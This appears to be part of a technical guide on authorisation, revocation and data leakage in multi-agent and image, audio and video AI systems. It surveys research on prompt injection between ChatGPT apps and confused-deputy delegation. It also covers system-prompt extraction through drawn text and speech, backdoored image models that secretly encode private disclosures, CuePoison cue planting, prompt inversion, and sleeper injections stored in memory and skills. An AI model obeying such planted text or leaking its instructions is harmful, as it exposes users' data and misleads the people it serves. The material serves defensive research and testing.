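| Give each agent an identity | The agent's permissions | Anything the agent may do for any user |
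| Narrow the permission at each step | The agent, the user and the limits of the task | Only what the task allows |

Forwarding the token would stop Ben from using the finance agent to exceed his own permissions. It would not stop the invoice payment if Ana is allowed to pay suppliers, because every agent in the chain would have her full authority. An ordinary token would also work for anyone who stole it.

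Giving each agent its own identity lets the operator limit what it can do, see which agent acted and switch one off without stopping the rest. But if the service receives only the finance agent's identity, that agent can become a confused deputy for anyone who sends it work. Surapani and colleagues find this gap in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents. When one agent there calls another, it uses its own role's permissions, and its credential doesn't identify the person it is working for.

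Permissions that can only shrink follow this rule:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ

P₀ is the user's entitlement, and each later P is the permission after another handover. The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. For the invoice task, the permissions might be:

- P₀: everything Ana may do at her twelve hotels
- P₁, for the planning agent: read the Lisbon hotel's invoice inbox for the next 15 minutes
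- P₂, for the finance agent: read the amounts on the invoices in that inbox

The planning agent's permission doesn't include payments, so the permission it passes to the finance agent can't include them either, whatever the planning agent writes in its request. Token formats such as macaroons and Biscuit already work this way, letting the holder add restrictions but not remove them. The payment service has to enforce the passed permission, and it must not accept the finance agent's standing credential instead.

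This method works best when each agent has its own identity. If the permission names the agent that may use it, and the service verifies that agent's identity, a thief can't use a stolen copy from elsewhere.

The permission still has to describe the task precisely. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and the permission allows a payment of up to $1,500. The agent finds a flight for $847. If an attacker got the agent to choose a $1,400 flight on the same day instead, the payment would still be within the limit.

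Someone also has to turn a request such as "book the cheapest flight" into a permission. As with lists of approved values, the agent's own model shouldn't decide this alone. The operator can write templates for common tasks, and the software can show the user the proposed limits for unusual ones before the agent starts.

Surapani and colleagues recommend stricter checks for riskier actions. An agent could read low-risk data with a narrow token. For medium-risk operations, the service would check both the agent and the user. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would need the user's approval again. To pay one of the invoices, Ana would approve that invoice and amount, and the software would issue a permission for a single payment.

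Existing standards cover parts of this problem. One extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs access to accounts, records on whose behalf a program acts, and another can carry details such as an amount. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, builds on OAuth, but its authorisation rules cover only the link between a client and a server. As of August 2026, Surapani and colleagues found no combination of standards that covered the whole chain.

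### Revoking permission during a task

If Ana changes her mind after the agents have started, the software has to revoke every permission that came from hers. Cancelling only the planning agent's work would leave in place any permission the finance agent already has.

Short lifetimes help, but a permission's expiry doesn't depend on whether the task is finished. A 15-minute permission may outlast a task that took two minutes, or expire halfway through a longer one. If services check only the expiry time, a 15-minute permission that Ana cancels after five minutes stays usable for another ten. To stop it sooner, the services must check a current list of revoked permissions before each call, or receive a notice as soon as she cancels.

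Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels after 45 minutes. The system should allow queries made before the cancellation and refuse one at minute 50, even if the agent has saved its credential. The operator also has to decide what happens to a query that is still running when the user cancels. For the hotel group, the payment service could recheck the permission immediately before sending money, since a payment may be difficult to reverse.

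Revoking an agent's access doesn't erase data it has already read. The operator would also have to delete saved copies and cancel queued calls. Surapani and colleagues list both as unsolved problems in current systems, and they found no standard way to revoke a payment permission during a task.

The software should revoke a permission when the user cancels, when the task is complete, when someone changes the agent's tools or when a security check finds a likely injection. Asking Ana to renew her permission every few minutes would be safer in theory, but she might start approving requests without reading them.

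### Text from one ChatGPT app that affects another

Connected apps can influence each other without passing on any credentials. In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps, which lets outside developers run apps inside a chat. By May 2026 there were 888 such apps. All the apps a user invokes in a chat share its context, and the model selects which app to call and what values to send it.

*Confused ChatGPT* tests what happens when one of these apps is malicious. The researchers built a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and another app that searches for hotels, and connected both to their own accounts. When the user asked about attractions in Tokyo, the malicious app gave a normal answer. It also used a standard function to send the model a follow-up message that planted false information about the user's destination.

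The researchers tested two versions of the attack. In one, the planted text took effect only when the user asked for hotels, making the model search in Osaka instead of Tokyo. In the other, the text made the model call the hotel app immediately, although the user hadn't asked for hotels. The malicious app had no right to call the hotel app itself, so it used the model as a confused deputy.

Both versions of the attack worked on all six models tested: o3, two GPT-5.2 models, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording because it treated the app's message as coming from the user. The researchers ran several fresh chats for each model but recorded only whether the attack worked, so the results don't show how often it would succeed. They also never submitted the malicious app to OpenAI's review, which might have rejected it.

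The follow-up function had two undocumented settings that made the attack stronger. One gave the app's text the same priority as the operator's instructions, and the other hid that text from the user. The attack also worked without these settings. The researchers found no outside developer using either setting in the 806 pieces of app code they analysed.

Removing the function would not solve the problem, because apps have other ways to put text into the model's context. A malicious description of an app's tool also changed how GPT-5.5 Thinking behaved. Instructions in one kind of tool result reached the model, but it did not follow them.

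The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which at the time classed prompt injection as a model behaviour issue rather than a platform flaw. Both settings were still available in May.

It is unclear whether they still are. The July and August 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* include changes to sign-in and to the data that controls a tool's visibility, but neither change separates one app's text from another's. In *Ui/message host implementation changed from window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage*, a developer reports that previously hidden follow-up messages now appear in the chat when sent through a newer interface. Users could notice a planted message, but the model would still read it.

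*Widget follow-up prompts fail to trigger connector tools* (2026), a post by another developer, reports that the older function was still in use on 3 August and that its follow-up messages could not trigger tools on GPT-5.5 Instant. This failure would block the immediate version of the attack on that model, but the developer reported it as a bug, and it may not affect other apps.

### Shared context or isolated apps

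Sharing context lets a user ask ChatGPT to compare prices in a hotel app with the points in a rewards app, or plan a trip with a flight app and a calendar. The follow-up function lets an app make requests of the model, as when a language-learning app asks for a practice sentence after a quiz. *Confused ChatGPT* warns that removing this function would break a substantial fraction of apps, but only 75 of the 888 apps (8.4%) used it.

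One proposed defense is to give each app its own context. The main model would send an app only a summary of the information it needs and inspect the app's answer before adding it to the main chat. An attractions app, for example, could then no longer write directly to the context from which the main model calls a hotel app.

The researchers acknowledge that this separation has a weakness. The main model has to read an app's answer to inspect it, so an instruction hidden in the answer could still influence the model. Ordinary software can check that a price is a number, but it can't reliably tell whether a sentence about the user's plans contains a disguised instruction.

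An operator can reduce the risk by limiting what apps may return. For example, a hotel search could return names, dates and prices in fixed fields, with no free text for the model to pass to other apps. But this would make it harder to combine apps in ways their developers hadn't planned, and it wouldn't catch a false value, such as the wrong city, in the correct field.

Narrow permissions would help only if they specified details such as the city. A general permission to search for hotels would still allow a search in Osaka, so the permission would have to be limited to Tokyo. Two other proposed safeguards are to label every message with the app that sent it and to ask the user before calling one app when another has just added text. The question should include the city so that the user can spot the change.

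### What current agent systems lack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from the assumption that an attacker completely controls what each agent's model writes. They derive eight requirements for limiting the damage:

- Every permission traces back to a person who granted it.
- Each handover can only narrow the permission.
- A credential works only for the agent that received it.
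- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys and other secrets change automatically.
- Revocation promptly reaches every service that checks permissions.
- A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of permissions.
- Software outside the model decides what to allow.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared these requirements with the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. None of the frameworks met any of the requirements, but none is presented as an authorisation system.

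MCP did better because its authorisation rules use short-lived tokens and tie each token to a particular server, but it has no way to narrow a permission at each handover. The paper's two tables give different ratings for how far MCP covers key changes, revocation and logging, so those ratings are uncertain.

Many MCP servers also don't use available protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 servers using OAuth that were tested in the survey had at least one authentication flaw.

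Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program between agents and tools that issues a narrower permission at each handover and checks every call. It resisted 11 direct attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a hijacked agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents forwarded a broad token.

The figure of 1.5 reflects how narrowly the researchers defined the simulated tasks, and a real task might need many more actions. A hijacked agent can still misuse every action its task allows. A stolen token also worked when the attacker could impersonate the agent it belonged to, so the broker depends on reliable checks of agents' identities. The tests didn't include a live model, and the researchers' company sells a product based on the same principles.

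Such checks are unlikely to be too slow to use. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, which is negligible next to a model's response time. A real deployment would also add network delays and require staff to run the broker.

The hotel group can install a broker for its own agents but can't make a supplier's agent use it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments without a central authority. The operator has less control in each than in the one before. The hotel group should therefore enforce its limits at the boundary of its own systems, where it can accept information from a supplier's agent but not let that agent authorise a payment.

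### How connections between agents change leakage

Each agent added to a system is another place where confidential data can end up. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tested this in 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario included a protected value, such as an account number or a legal strategy, and rules about which agents could receive it. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the number of agents and the connections between them.

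In the main test, which used the model Qwen3-32B with LangGraph, they measured how often the value reached an agent that wasn't in the original pair:

| Arrangement | Scenarios in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|
| Original two agents | 0% |
| One coordinator and six workers | 34.4–38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents, all connected to each other | 43.1–47.8% |
| Seven agents in a two-level hierarchy | 49.9–52.2% |

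The 0% is true by definition because the original pair had no added agents. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so the connections mainly affected who received the data. The rules counted every added agent as unauthorised, but a real operator might add an agent because it needs the data.

Adding agents didn't always increase exposure. With no attacker, the value reached an added agent in 45.6% of scenarios with four connected agents and 44.7% with ten. The rate varied more by model, and across the larger arrangements it was 57.1% to 65.8% for GPT-5-mini and 9.3% to 11.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

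The framework also changed the result. In the hierarchy, added agents received the value in 49.9% of LangGraph scenarios and 24.7% of AutoGen scenarios. When the value had to pass through at least one other agent first, the rate was 60.3% in LangGraph and 2.8% in AutoGen. A likely reason is that LangGraph kept earlier information in a shared state, while AutoGen's agents had to repeat it in each message. An operator who maps only the links between agents would miss this difference.

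Ogundoyin and Ikram then tested a filter that checks who will receive a sensitive value before deciding whether to remove it. It let through 29.25% of unauthorised disclosures, about the same as a filter that removed every sensitive value it detected (28.3%). It preserved 94.1% of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5% for the simpler filter. The figures for authorised disclosures are based on only 303 cases, and the paper reports that 0% survived with no filter, which is puzzling because all of them should have.

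The filter's main weakness was detection, since 95.5% of the remaining disclosures involved values it had never recognised as sensitive. It missed information that depends on context, such as a legal strategy, more often than names or account numbers. Many messages also didn't identify their recipient, so the filter had to fall back on general rules.

Agents may also expose protected information by combining pieces that are harmless on their own. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits what an agent may learn by combining data from several permitted tools, and they consider this the largest gap in current systems. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases in which two agents' information together revealed a protected value that neither had alone, and confirmed none in 172,949 pairs. The leaks in their tests came from agents passing the value on directly, though other data might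 still allow this kind of inference.

The hotel group could prevent many of these direct leaks by giving each agent only the fields it needs. To check an invoice, the finance agent needs the supplier, the amount and the due date, but not the emails the planning agent read to find them. If ordinary software copies only those three fields, a guest's passport number in one of the emails won't reach the finance agent, even if no filter recognises it as sensitive.

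## Preventing leaks between text, image, audio and video models

The hotel group's image model, like its finance agent, should receive only the information its task requires. Otherwise, confidential text such as the minimum room rate can end up on one of Ben's posters, where a filter that searches only text replies won't find it.

### How hidden text reaches a picture

A common design works in four steps:

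1. The software adds the user's request to a context that already holds the system prompt and often earlier messages or saved notes.
2. A language model reads all of this and writes a description.
3. A media model turns the description into a picture, a recording or a video.
4. The software checks the result and sends it to the user.

Developers include the second step because picture quality depends heavily on the description, and many people type only a few words. But the step can also leak hidden text, since the media model can't identify which words in the description are confidential.

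Developers also train language models to refuse requests for their system prompts. This behavioural control may work less well when someone asks for a picture or a voice-over instead of a written answer.

### Recraft's rules in pictures

Invicti's *System prompt exposure* (2024) describes an early case involving Recraft v3, then the top-ranked image generator. Recraft could do things that image models normally can't, such as arithmetic. When a researcher at Invicti, a web security company, asked for a picture of a sheet of paper with the result of a sum, Recraft drew the answer, while a rival model, Flux, only copied the sum. The researcher concluded that a language model was rewriting requests before the image model drew them. One picture gave the language model's name as Anthropic's Claude.

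The researcher then got Recraft to draw parts of the rewriting instructions. A program sent the same request 25 times and got back different fragments, because image generators vary their output. Many of the pictures were unusable. GPT-4o read the rest and merged the fragments into 19 rules, such as translating requests into English and correcting spelling mistakes.

The researcher had no original to check these rules against, and GPT-4o may have filled gaps where the drawn text was garbled. However, two pictures happened to contain sample requests that the researcher didn't recognise. Recraft confirmed that these came from its system prompt, where they showed Claude how to rewrite users' requests. Recraft's confirmation shows that real instructions leaked, but it doesn't verify the wording of each rule. Invicti reports no leak of customer data and no change to the product.

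### Sora 2's instructions in speech

Mindgard's *Inside OpenAI Sora 2* (2025) describes a similar leak from OpenAI's video generator, which could also produce speech. Mindgard, an AI security company, tried several kinds of output:

| Output | What Mindgard recovered |
|---|---|
| Written reply | Nothing, because Sora refused |
| Words drawn in a video | Short fragments, with letters that warped from frame to frame |
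| Barcodes, QR codes and grids of coloured squares | Patterns that looked right but didn't decode correctly |
| Speech | Most of the text, in short pieces |

Image and video models generate pixels that look plausible but may not be exact enough for a barcode reader. Speech suits text better because the words come in order and software can transcribe them reliably. The researchers tried speech only after they saw a mention of audio transcripts in a leaked fragment recovered from a video.

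They joined the transcribed pieces into a text of about 400 words. It contained instructions for the model to write captions for the video and its sound, avoid known song lyrics and copyrighted characters, and use certain default settings. Mindgard described the content as "not highly sensitive".

Mindgard judged accuracy by how clear the speech was and how well the pieces fitted together. It published no error rate and acknowledged that the order of the pieces was probably not exact. One sentence appears twice, which may be a mistake in joining the pieces or a repetition in the original.

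OpenAI replied on 5 November 2025 that it knew people could extract system prompts in general, and asked to see a draft of the post. It acknowledged the draft two days later. Mindgard's timeline lists no fix and no confirmation that the text was correct. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access.

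### How much text fits into short clips

Sora's clips lasted only about 15 seconds, which limited how much each could reveal. The number of clips an attacker needs is:

n = ⌈60W / (r × d)⌉

W is the number of words in the hidden text, r is the speaking rate in words per minute, and d is the length of a clip in seconds. The brackets mean rounding up. Reading 1,000 words at 150 words a minute takes 400 seconds. Dividing that by 15 seconds per clip gives 26.7, so the attacker needs 27 clips of up to 37 or 38 words each. If a quarter of the clips were unusable, the attacker would need to generate about 36.

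Doubling the speaking rate or the clip length would cut the number from 27 to 14. Mindgard used faster speech, and TechInformed reports that OpenAI added longer videos for developers in March 2026. Clip length is a product setting that may change, so an operator shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard.

Mindgard recommends limiting output length and watching for repeated requests for internal details. These measures would make a long document harder to extract, since 27 similar requests are easier to notice than one. They wouldn't protect the minimum room rate, because "ninety euros" fits into a single clip.

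Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of systems that combine several media, use a formula from communications engineering to compare safeguards:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity, B its bandwidth, S the signal strength and N the noise. If S/N is 15, capacity is 4B. Doubling the noise lowers it to about 3.1B, while halving the bandwidth lowers it to 2B. In the survey, bandwidth stands for the information and actions that the system permits, so the formula suggests that restricting what may pass between models works better than making the output harder to read. This is an analogy and can't predict how many words a picture will leak. But the Recraft case fits it, because garbled lettering slowed the researcher without stopping the leak.

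### Leaked instructions and leaked customer data

The Recraft and Sora researchers recovered only system prompt instructions, which are usually the same for many users, and not customer data belonging to a particular person or organisation. The harm from such a leak depends on what the operator wrote in the prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends treating prompts as configuration that someone may recover, and never as secure storage.

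According to OWASP, system prompts don't need to be secret because nobody should put sensitive information in them. Mindgard's *Lights, Camera… Leakage* points out that, in practice, developers often put security rules in them, and an attacker who has read those rules can plan around them. It therefore advises treating prompts as confidential. The hotel group can follow both recommendations by removing the minimum rate from the prompt and keeping the rest confidential.

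There is less evidence that customer data leaks this way. In one accidental case, the software developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, and it added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay" to the picture. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that a portrait based on saved memories showed the reporter wearing a wedding ring from a marriage that had ended. Both pictures included private context, but only the user's own. If an assistant pooled its users' memories, the same mechanism could put one customer's details in another's picture.

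Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, tested deliberate attacks on stored records. They built systems that search a database of images and pass the closest match to a model. In 500 queries to a medical image database, the search returned 101 different images. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced near copies of 46 to 81 of these, depending on the similarity measure. The attackers used random text to trigger the search, so they didn't need to know what the database held.

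Images can also leak as text. When the database held handwritten pages, Gemini's written answers reproduced more than 80% of the words on each of the 75 pages the search returned. A check for copied images alone would have missed this. The researchers also report leaks from databases of recorded speech.

The records came from research datasets, the models are now old, and the search didn't check which user was making the request. Filtering the search results by the signed-in user would have kept other people's records from reaching the model. These tests show that media models can reproduce private records from their context, but they aren't evidence that a commercial service has revealed one customer's records to another through images or speech.

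### Private details in invisible marks

An image can also reveal something about a conversation without showing any words. Some newer models, called unified models, handle both text and images in one shared context. *The Poisoned Conversation* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether private remarks made earlier in a chat affected later, unrelated images from two such models, BAGEL and OmniGen2.

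A classifier did little better than chance at identifying which BAGEL images followed a private remark. OmniGen2 leaked more, and some of its images showed signs of pregnancy after a user mentioned being pregnant. Leaks from unmodified models were therefore either weak or visible to the user.

The researchers then modified the models to leak secretly, as an attacker could before sharing a model for others to download. They trained software to hide a short code in an image and read it back, then fine-tuned the model to add the code only when the conversation contained a certain kind of disclosure, such as a religion or an illness. The user sees an ordinary picture, but anyone who obtains it and has the matching software can check for the code. This leak can occur even when the model runs entirely on the user's own computer.

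Across 13 kinds of disclosure, the reader detected an average of 70.0% while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. For depression, it detected every disclosure in OmniGen2's images at the same false-positive rate. Up to three unrelated exchanges separated the disclosure from the image request. The codes mostly survived resizing, blurring and compression.

A 1% error rate matters when disclosures are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images followed a disclosure, a reader with the average detection rate would correctly flag 70 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. Only about 41% of the flagged images would have followed a disclosure, so the codes would identify individuals less reliably than the detection rates suggest.

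Output checks performed poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers without the attacker's reader scored between 0.461 and 0.786. Scanners for prompt injection flagged none of the conversations, because a remark about one's health doesn't resemble an attack. Braun and colleagues recommend starting a new chat for image requests after sharing anything sensitive. This matters more in a shared conversation, where the person who requests the image may not be the one who shared the sensitive information.

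### Cues carried from one image model to the next

An image can reveal what an earlier model read, and it can also influence the next model. *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (Sun, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called CuePoison. The attacker modifies an image generator so that its pictures contain a faint pattern, such as a car maker's logo, and shares the generator online. A user makes a picture with it and later asks a separate, unmodified editing model to add a car. The editing model picks up the pattern and adds a car of that brand, even though the user didn't name one.

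The pattern acts as a hint and contains no written command. It works best when the edit is related to the pattern and the background is plain. In a preliminary test with a faint Mercedes-Benz logo, the logo appeared in 45% of pictures when the edit added a car, but in only 3% when the edit added a laptop. When the edit added a car and the background was detailed, the rate was 1%.

For the main test, the researchers trained generators for six patterns, three of them company logos, and used models from Google and OpenAI as editors. Thirty volunteers looked for the patterns before and after editing. The generators put the pattern into 84.17% of their pictures, and the researchers calculated an end-to-end success rate of 48.13%, which means the editors drew the pattern in about 57% of the pictures that contained it.

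The 48.13% covers only edits related to the pattern, so the rate for all edits would be lower. It also includes some pictures that would have shown the pattern anyway, since an editor asked for a storm may draw a tornado unprompted. A successfully planted pattern raised the rate, as judged by the volunteers, by an average of 39.9 percentage points over the same edits without a planted pattern. In 63.66% of the successful attacks, people hadn't noticed the pattern before editing.

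CuePoison alters pictures and doesn't disclose data, but in a shared deployment one person's choice of image generator could affect everyone who later edits the pictures it makes. Resizing, screenshots and re-encoding didn't reliably remove the patterns, so the hotel group should control which generators its staff can install. As with logos planted in a shared image cache, the user may see only an odd picture with no obvious source.

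### Prompts inferred from finished output

An attacker may also work out a prompt from the output alone. *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to do this for text, images and video. The attacker needs access to the same kind of generator and some examples of its output, but not the victim's account.

The attacker first collects many pairs of prompts and outputs and trains an inversion model to predict the prompt from the output. The attacker then improves the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding reconstructions that share enough word sequences with the true prompt and penalising those that don't.

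The researchers measured this overlap with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1. For images and video they used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context. The table gives their results and those of the best rival method:

| Output | Measure | Ye and colleagues | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that follows an instruction | BLEU | 0.593 | 0.383 |
| Answers to questions | BLEU | 0.627 | 0.445 |
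| Pictures of everyday scenes | BERTScore | 0.951 | 0.862 |
| Pictures from detailed art prompts | BERTScore | 0.932 | 0.853 |
| Video | BERTScore | 0.915 | Not tested |

PEZ, a rival method, had a BERTScore of 0.802 on the everyday scenes even though its published examples are mostly gibberish, so a score of 0.951 doesn't mean that 95% of the prompt was correct. The examples are more informative. From a picture of an aircraft over grass, the method that scored 0.951 recovered the exact prompt, "A small plane is taking off from a grassy field."

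The medical examples show the privacy risk more clearly. In one, a patient told a chatbot they had osteomyelitis, a bone infection, and asked which drugs to take. The method reconstructed the question almost exactly, including the diagnosis, from a reply that listed only drugs. The researchers selected these examples and gave no overall success rate for medical data.

This method works only if the output contains some trace of what the attacker wants. Ye and colleagues point out that "50" could be the answer to a question about the number of US states or about 100 minus 50. Likewise, a confidential rate in the description of a poster would be safe from this method if it didn't affect the picture. Ye and colleagues didn't test audio, but they suggest transcribing it first.

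They tried two defences against their own method. Slight noise in a picture or a few synonyms in a text made little difference, while heavy noise and thorough rewriting worked but changed the output considerably. Limiting the attacker to a fifth of the training examples reduced the attack's performance by only about 5% to 8%. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* (2026) likewise found that altering images to mislead the inversion model gave limited protection once attackers adapted. Watermarks in the images worked better for detecting stolen prompts, but detection comes only after the information has leaked.

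Access controls on the prompt can't prevent people from inferring private information from the output. If the assistant uses private notes about a guest to write a letter to an outside company, the operator should check the letter for details that would let the company infer what is in the notes, as well as for direct quotes.

### Why harmful-content filters miss confidential text

OpenAI was already checking Sora's speech when Mindgard recovered the instructions. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published five weeks earlier, describes automated systems that scanned video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts for nudity, self-harm, violence, extremism and similar content. In OpenAI's tests, these systems blocked 95.10% to 99.70% of unsafe content, depending on the category. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes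 checks with the same purpose in 2026.

Those rates don't measure whether confidential information is protected. An instruction to write a caption isn't violent or sexual, so a filter for harmful content isn't designed to block it. Whether information is confidential also depends on who receives it. The same text stating the minimum room rate can be shown to Ana but not to Ben. To enforce this, the software must check who is asking and what information that person is allowed to see.

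### Withholding, labelling and checking

An operator can keep secrets out of the description, track the sources behind each picture, or search the finished output for confidential text. These controls fail in different ways:

| Control | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding secrets from the language model that writes the description | Any leak of the withheld text, in any medium | Secrets that someone puts in the request |
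| Source labels kept by ordinary software | Delivery to people who may not see one of the sources | Sources with wrong or missing labels |
| Text recognition and transcription | Readable or audible words that match a known secret | Paraphrases, scattered fragments and hidden codes |

Withholding the secret is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on recognising a leak. The secret has to stay out of the context of the model that writes the description, as well as the image model's input. If the writing model can read the minimum rate, its behaviour determines whether the rate reaches the image model.

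The hotel group could therefore use a separate language model session for pictures. Ordinary software would give it Ben's request, the public style guide and the advertised prices, but not the assistant's system prompt or conversation history. But Ben couldn't then ask for a poster about "the event we discussed"; he would have to describe the event again or choose which details to copy. A unified model has no separate description that software could inspect, so the operator would have to start a new conversation containing only approved material.

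### Labels that survive a change of medium

Where a picture has to draw on restricted material, the software can calculate who may see the result:

Readers(output) = Readers(x₁) ∩ Readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ Readers(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are all the items in the model's context, Readers(x) is the set of people who may see item x, and ∩ means the people who belong to every set. If Ben's request is open to all staff at his hotel and the system prompt contains a rate that only managers may see, only that hotel's managers may receive the poster. The software would withhold it from Ben without having to find the rate in the picture. ADEPT's secrecy levels followed the same idea, but sets of readers also work for hotels that are equal in rank.

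The rule is strict because it counts every item in the context, whether or not the model used it. A poster is meant for guests, so everything in the context would have to be public. If the context held a long conversation, the software would block nearly every picture. Labels therefore work best with a small context. A manager may sometimes need to approve an exception after looking at the result.

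The software should store the label in its own records and copy it to every new version, such as a transcript, a caption or an edited image. A label written in the picture or the prompt could get lost, or a model could change it. The standard origin data that OpenAI attached to Sora's videos can't replace the label, because it shows that Sora made a video but not which private text the model had read.

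The software's records should also show that words recognised in a guest's photo came from the guest. In the CuePoison case, a label naming the generator would help the operator find other affected pictures, but wouldn't stop the editor from responding to the pattern.

### Reading the output before delivery

Text recognition can extract words from pictures and video frames, and transcription can extract them from speech. The software can then check those words against a list of secrets. This would probably have caught the room rate on Ben's poster if the lettering was clear. The software has to check frames throughout a video, because words may be readable only briefly.

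The Recraft and Sora researchers used the same tools to read the leaked text, but they could combine many outputs. A check that examines each picture separately may find only a few garbled words in each and let every picture through. The operator could compare a user's recent outputs as a group, but this would require storing them for longer and would raise more false alarms.

When an image generator draws text in a picture, the meaning of that text can also affect the rest of the picture. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) tested six image generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2, by giving each one text to draw and then using text recognition to cover the words. The rest of the picture still showed things that only the text had mentioned. If the text included a confidential plan to close a hotel's pool, the picture might still show an empty pool after the sentence was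 blurred.

Checking outputs is still a useful backup, since someone may put a secret in the style guide by mistake. If a check finds one, the software should withhold the whole picture or recording and generate a new one without the secret in the context, because covering the words may leave other traces of the secret.

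## Testing whether the separation holds

An operator can design every control correctly and still leave a gap, for example if a developer adds a tool without the tenant filter or an administrator gives someone the wrong role. To find such gaps, a tester has to sign in as each kind of user and try to reach what that user shouldn't be able to reach. Testers should use made-up data on a system the operator owns, and follow the rules of any outside provider the system uses.

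### Test accounts and marked records

The hotel group could run its tests on a copy of the system, with invented bookings for all 40 hotels. It needs four test accounts, with the same permissions as Ben, one of his colleagues at the same hotel, Dina at another hotel, and Ana. It also needs an email address without an account, for a tester to use as the guest. Testers can use Ben's account to test horizontal risk against his colleague's and Dina's accounts, and vertical risk against Ana's.

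The tester then plants a marked record in every place that holds data, including bookings, private notes, hotel notes, supplier logins and the system prompt. Each record contains a random string that appears nowhere else, so a string in the wrong reply identifies the record that leaked. A model may paraphrase a record and leave out the string, so each record should also contain an unusual fact, such as a room rate of €87.31. Before the test starts, the tester writes down which accounts are allowed to see which records.

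*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* used this design on a live memory service. Four groups of six agents shared one customer account. One agent in each group saved two marked notes, one for its group and one for itself. All 24 agents then looked for all eight notes, which made 192 requests, 164 of them forbidden and 28 permitted. The researchers calculated two rates:

Leak rate = forbidden notes returned ÷ forbidden requests

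Miss rate = permitted notes not returned ÷ permitted requests

Counting missed permitted notes as well as leaked forbidden ones prevents a service that refuses everything from passing the test. The search function leaked 72 of the 164 forbidden notes (43.9%) and missed 4 of the 28 permitted ones (14.3%).

Fetching notes by their ID returned all 164 forbidden notes, but the tester's key covered the whole customer account, so this alone didn't prove a fault. The researchers tried again with keys tied to single agents. An agent without permission to read other groups' notes still got one, because this route checked only the customer account, not the agent's identity. In a retest after a fix, the service blocked all 36 forbidden fetches and allowed all 48 permitted ones. The same team built the service and the test, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence. The hotel's tester should likewise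 use staff members' credentials, because an administrator's key can hide a fault or suggest one that isn't there.

### Reads, changed actions and changed accounts

Exposure, behaviour and state change need separate checks, as they did with stored passwords. The tester can use these three on every channel that users share:

- **Reads:** Search for the marks in everything a session received, including the context, tool results, messages between agents, and words in pictures or recordings.
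- **Changed actions:** Have Ben's account set a harmless rule, such as adding a marked phrase to check-out letters. Run Dina's task with and without Ben's earlier session and compare the tool calls, which is also what MURMUR counted.
- **Changed accounts:** Compare each test account's data before and after, including its accounts with suppliers.

Caches need a separate check because they leak through timing and billing. The tester can send a text from Ben's account, then send the same text from Dina's and compare the response time and number of cached tokens with those for a new text.

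A test can find no leaks simply because the attack would not have worked on any system. To rule this out, the tester should first run the attack on a copy with the control switched off. Arceo and Narsing (2026) did this for document search in *Securing the Agent*. Without a permission check, the search returned other tenants' data in 98% to 100% of probes, and with the check the leaks stopped.

### Testing after the attacker has left

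Many tests end with the request in which the agent reads the attacker's text. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this can be misleading. They tested seven models on 1,896 cases of a "Sleeper Attack". In some cases, the attack had to succeed during the request in which the agent read the text. In the others, it could cause harm only during a later, ordinary request. Until then, the text stayed in the conversation, in memory or in skills, which are saved instructions that an agent reuses for a type of task.

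The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the seven models:

| What the attacker planted | Same request | Later, through conversation | Later, through memory | Later, through skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to act on later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

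The second row would look almost perfectly safe in a test of single requests. Some models had even larger gaps. GPT-5.4 acted on false information in 0.7% of same-request cases and 63.3% of later cases with skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted instructions less often than DeepSeek-R1 within the same request (6.2% against 17.9%), but it followed them more often through skills (92.6% against 57.4%). An operator who chose between them on the same-request score could have picked the worse model for an agent that saves skills.

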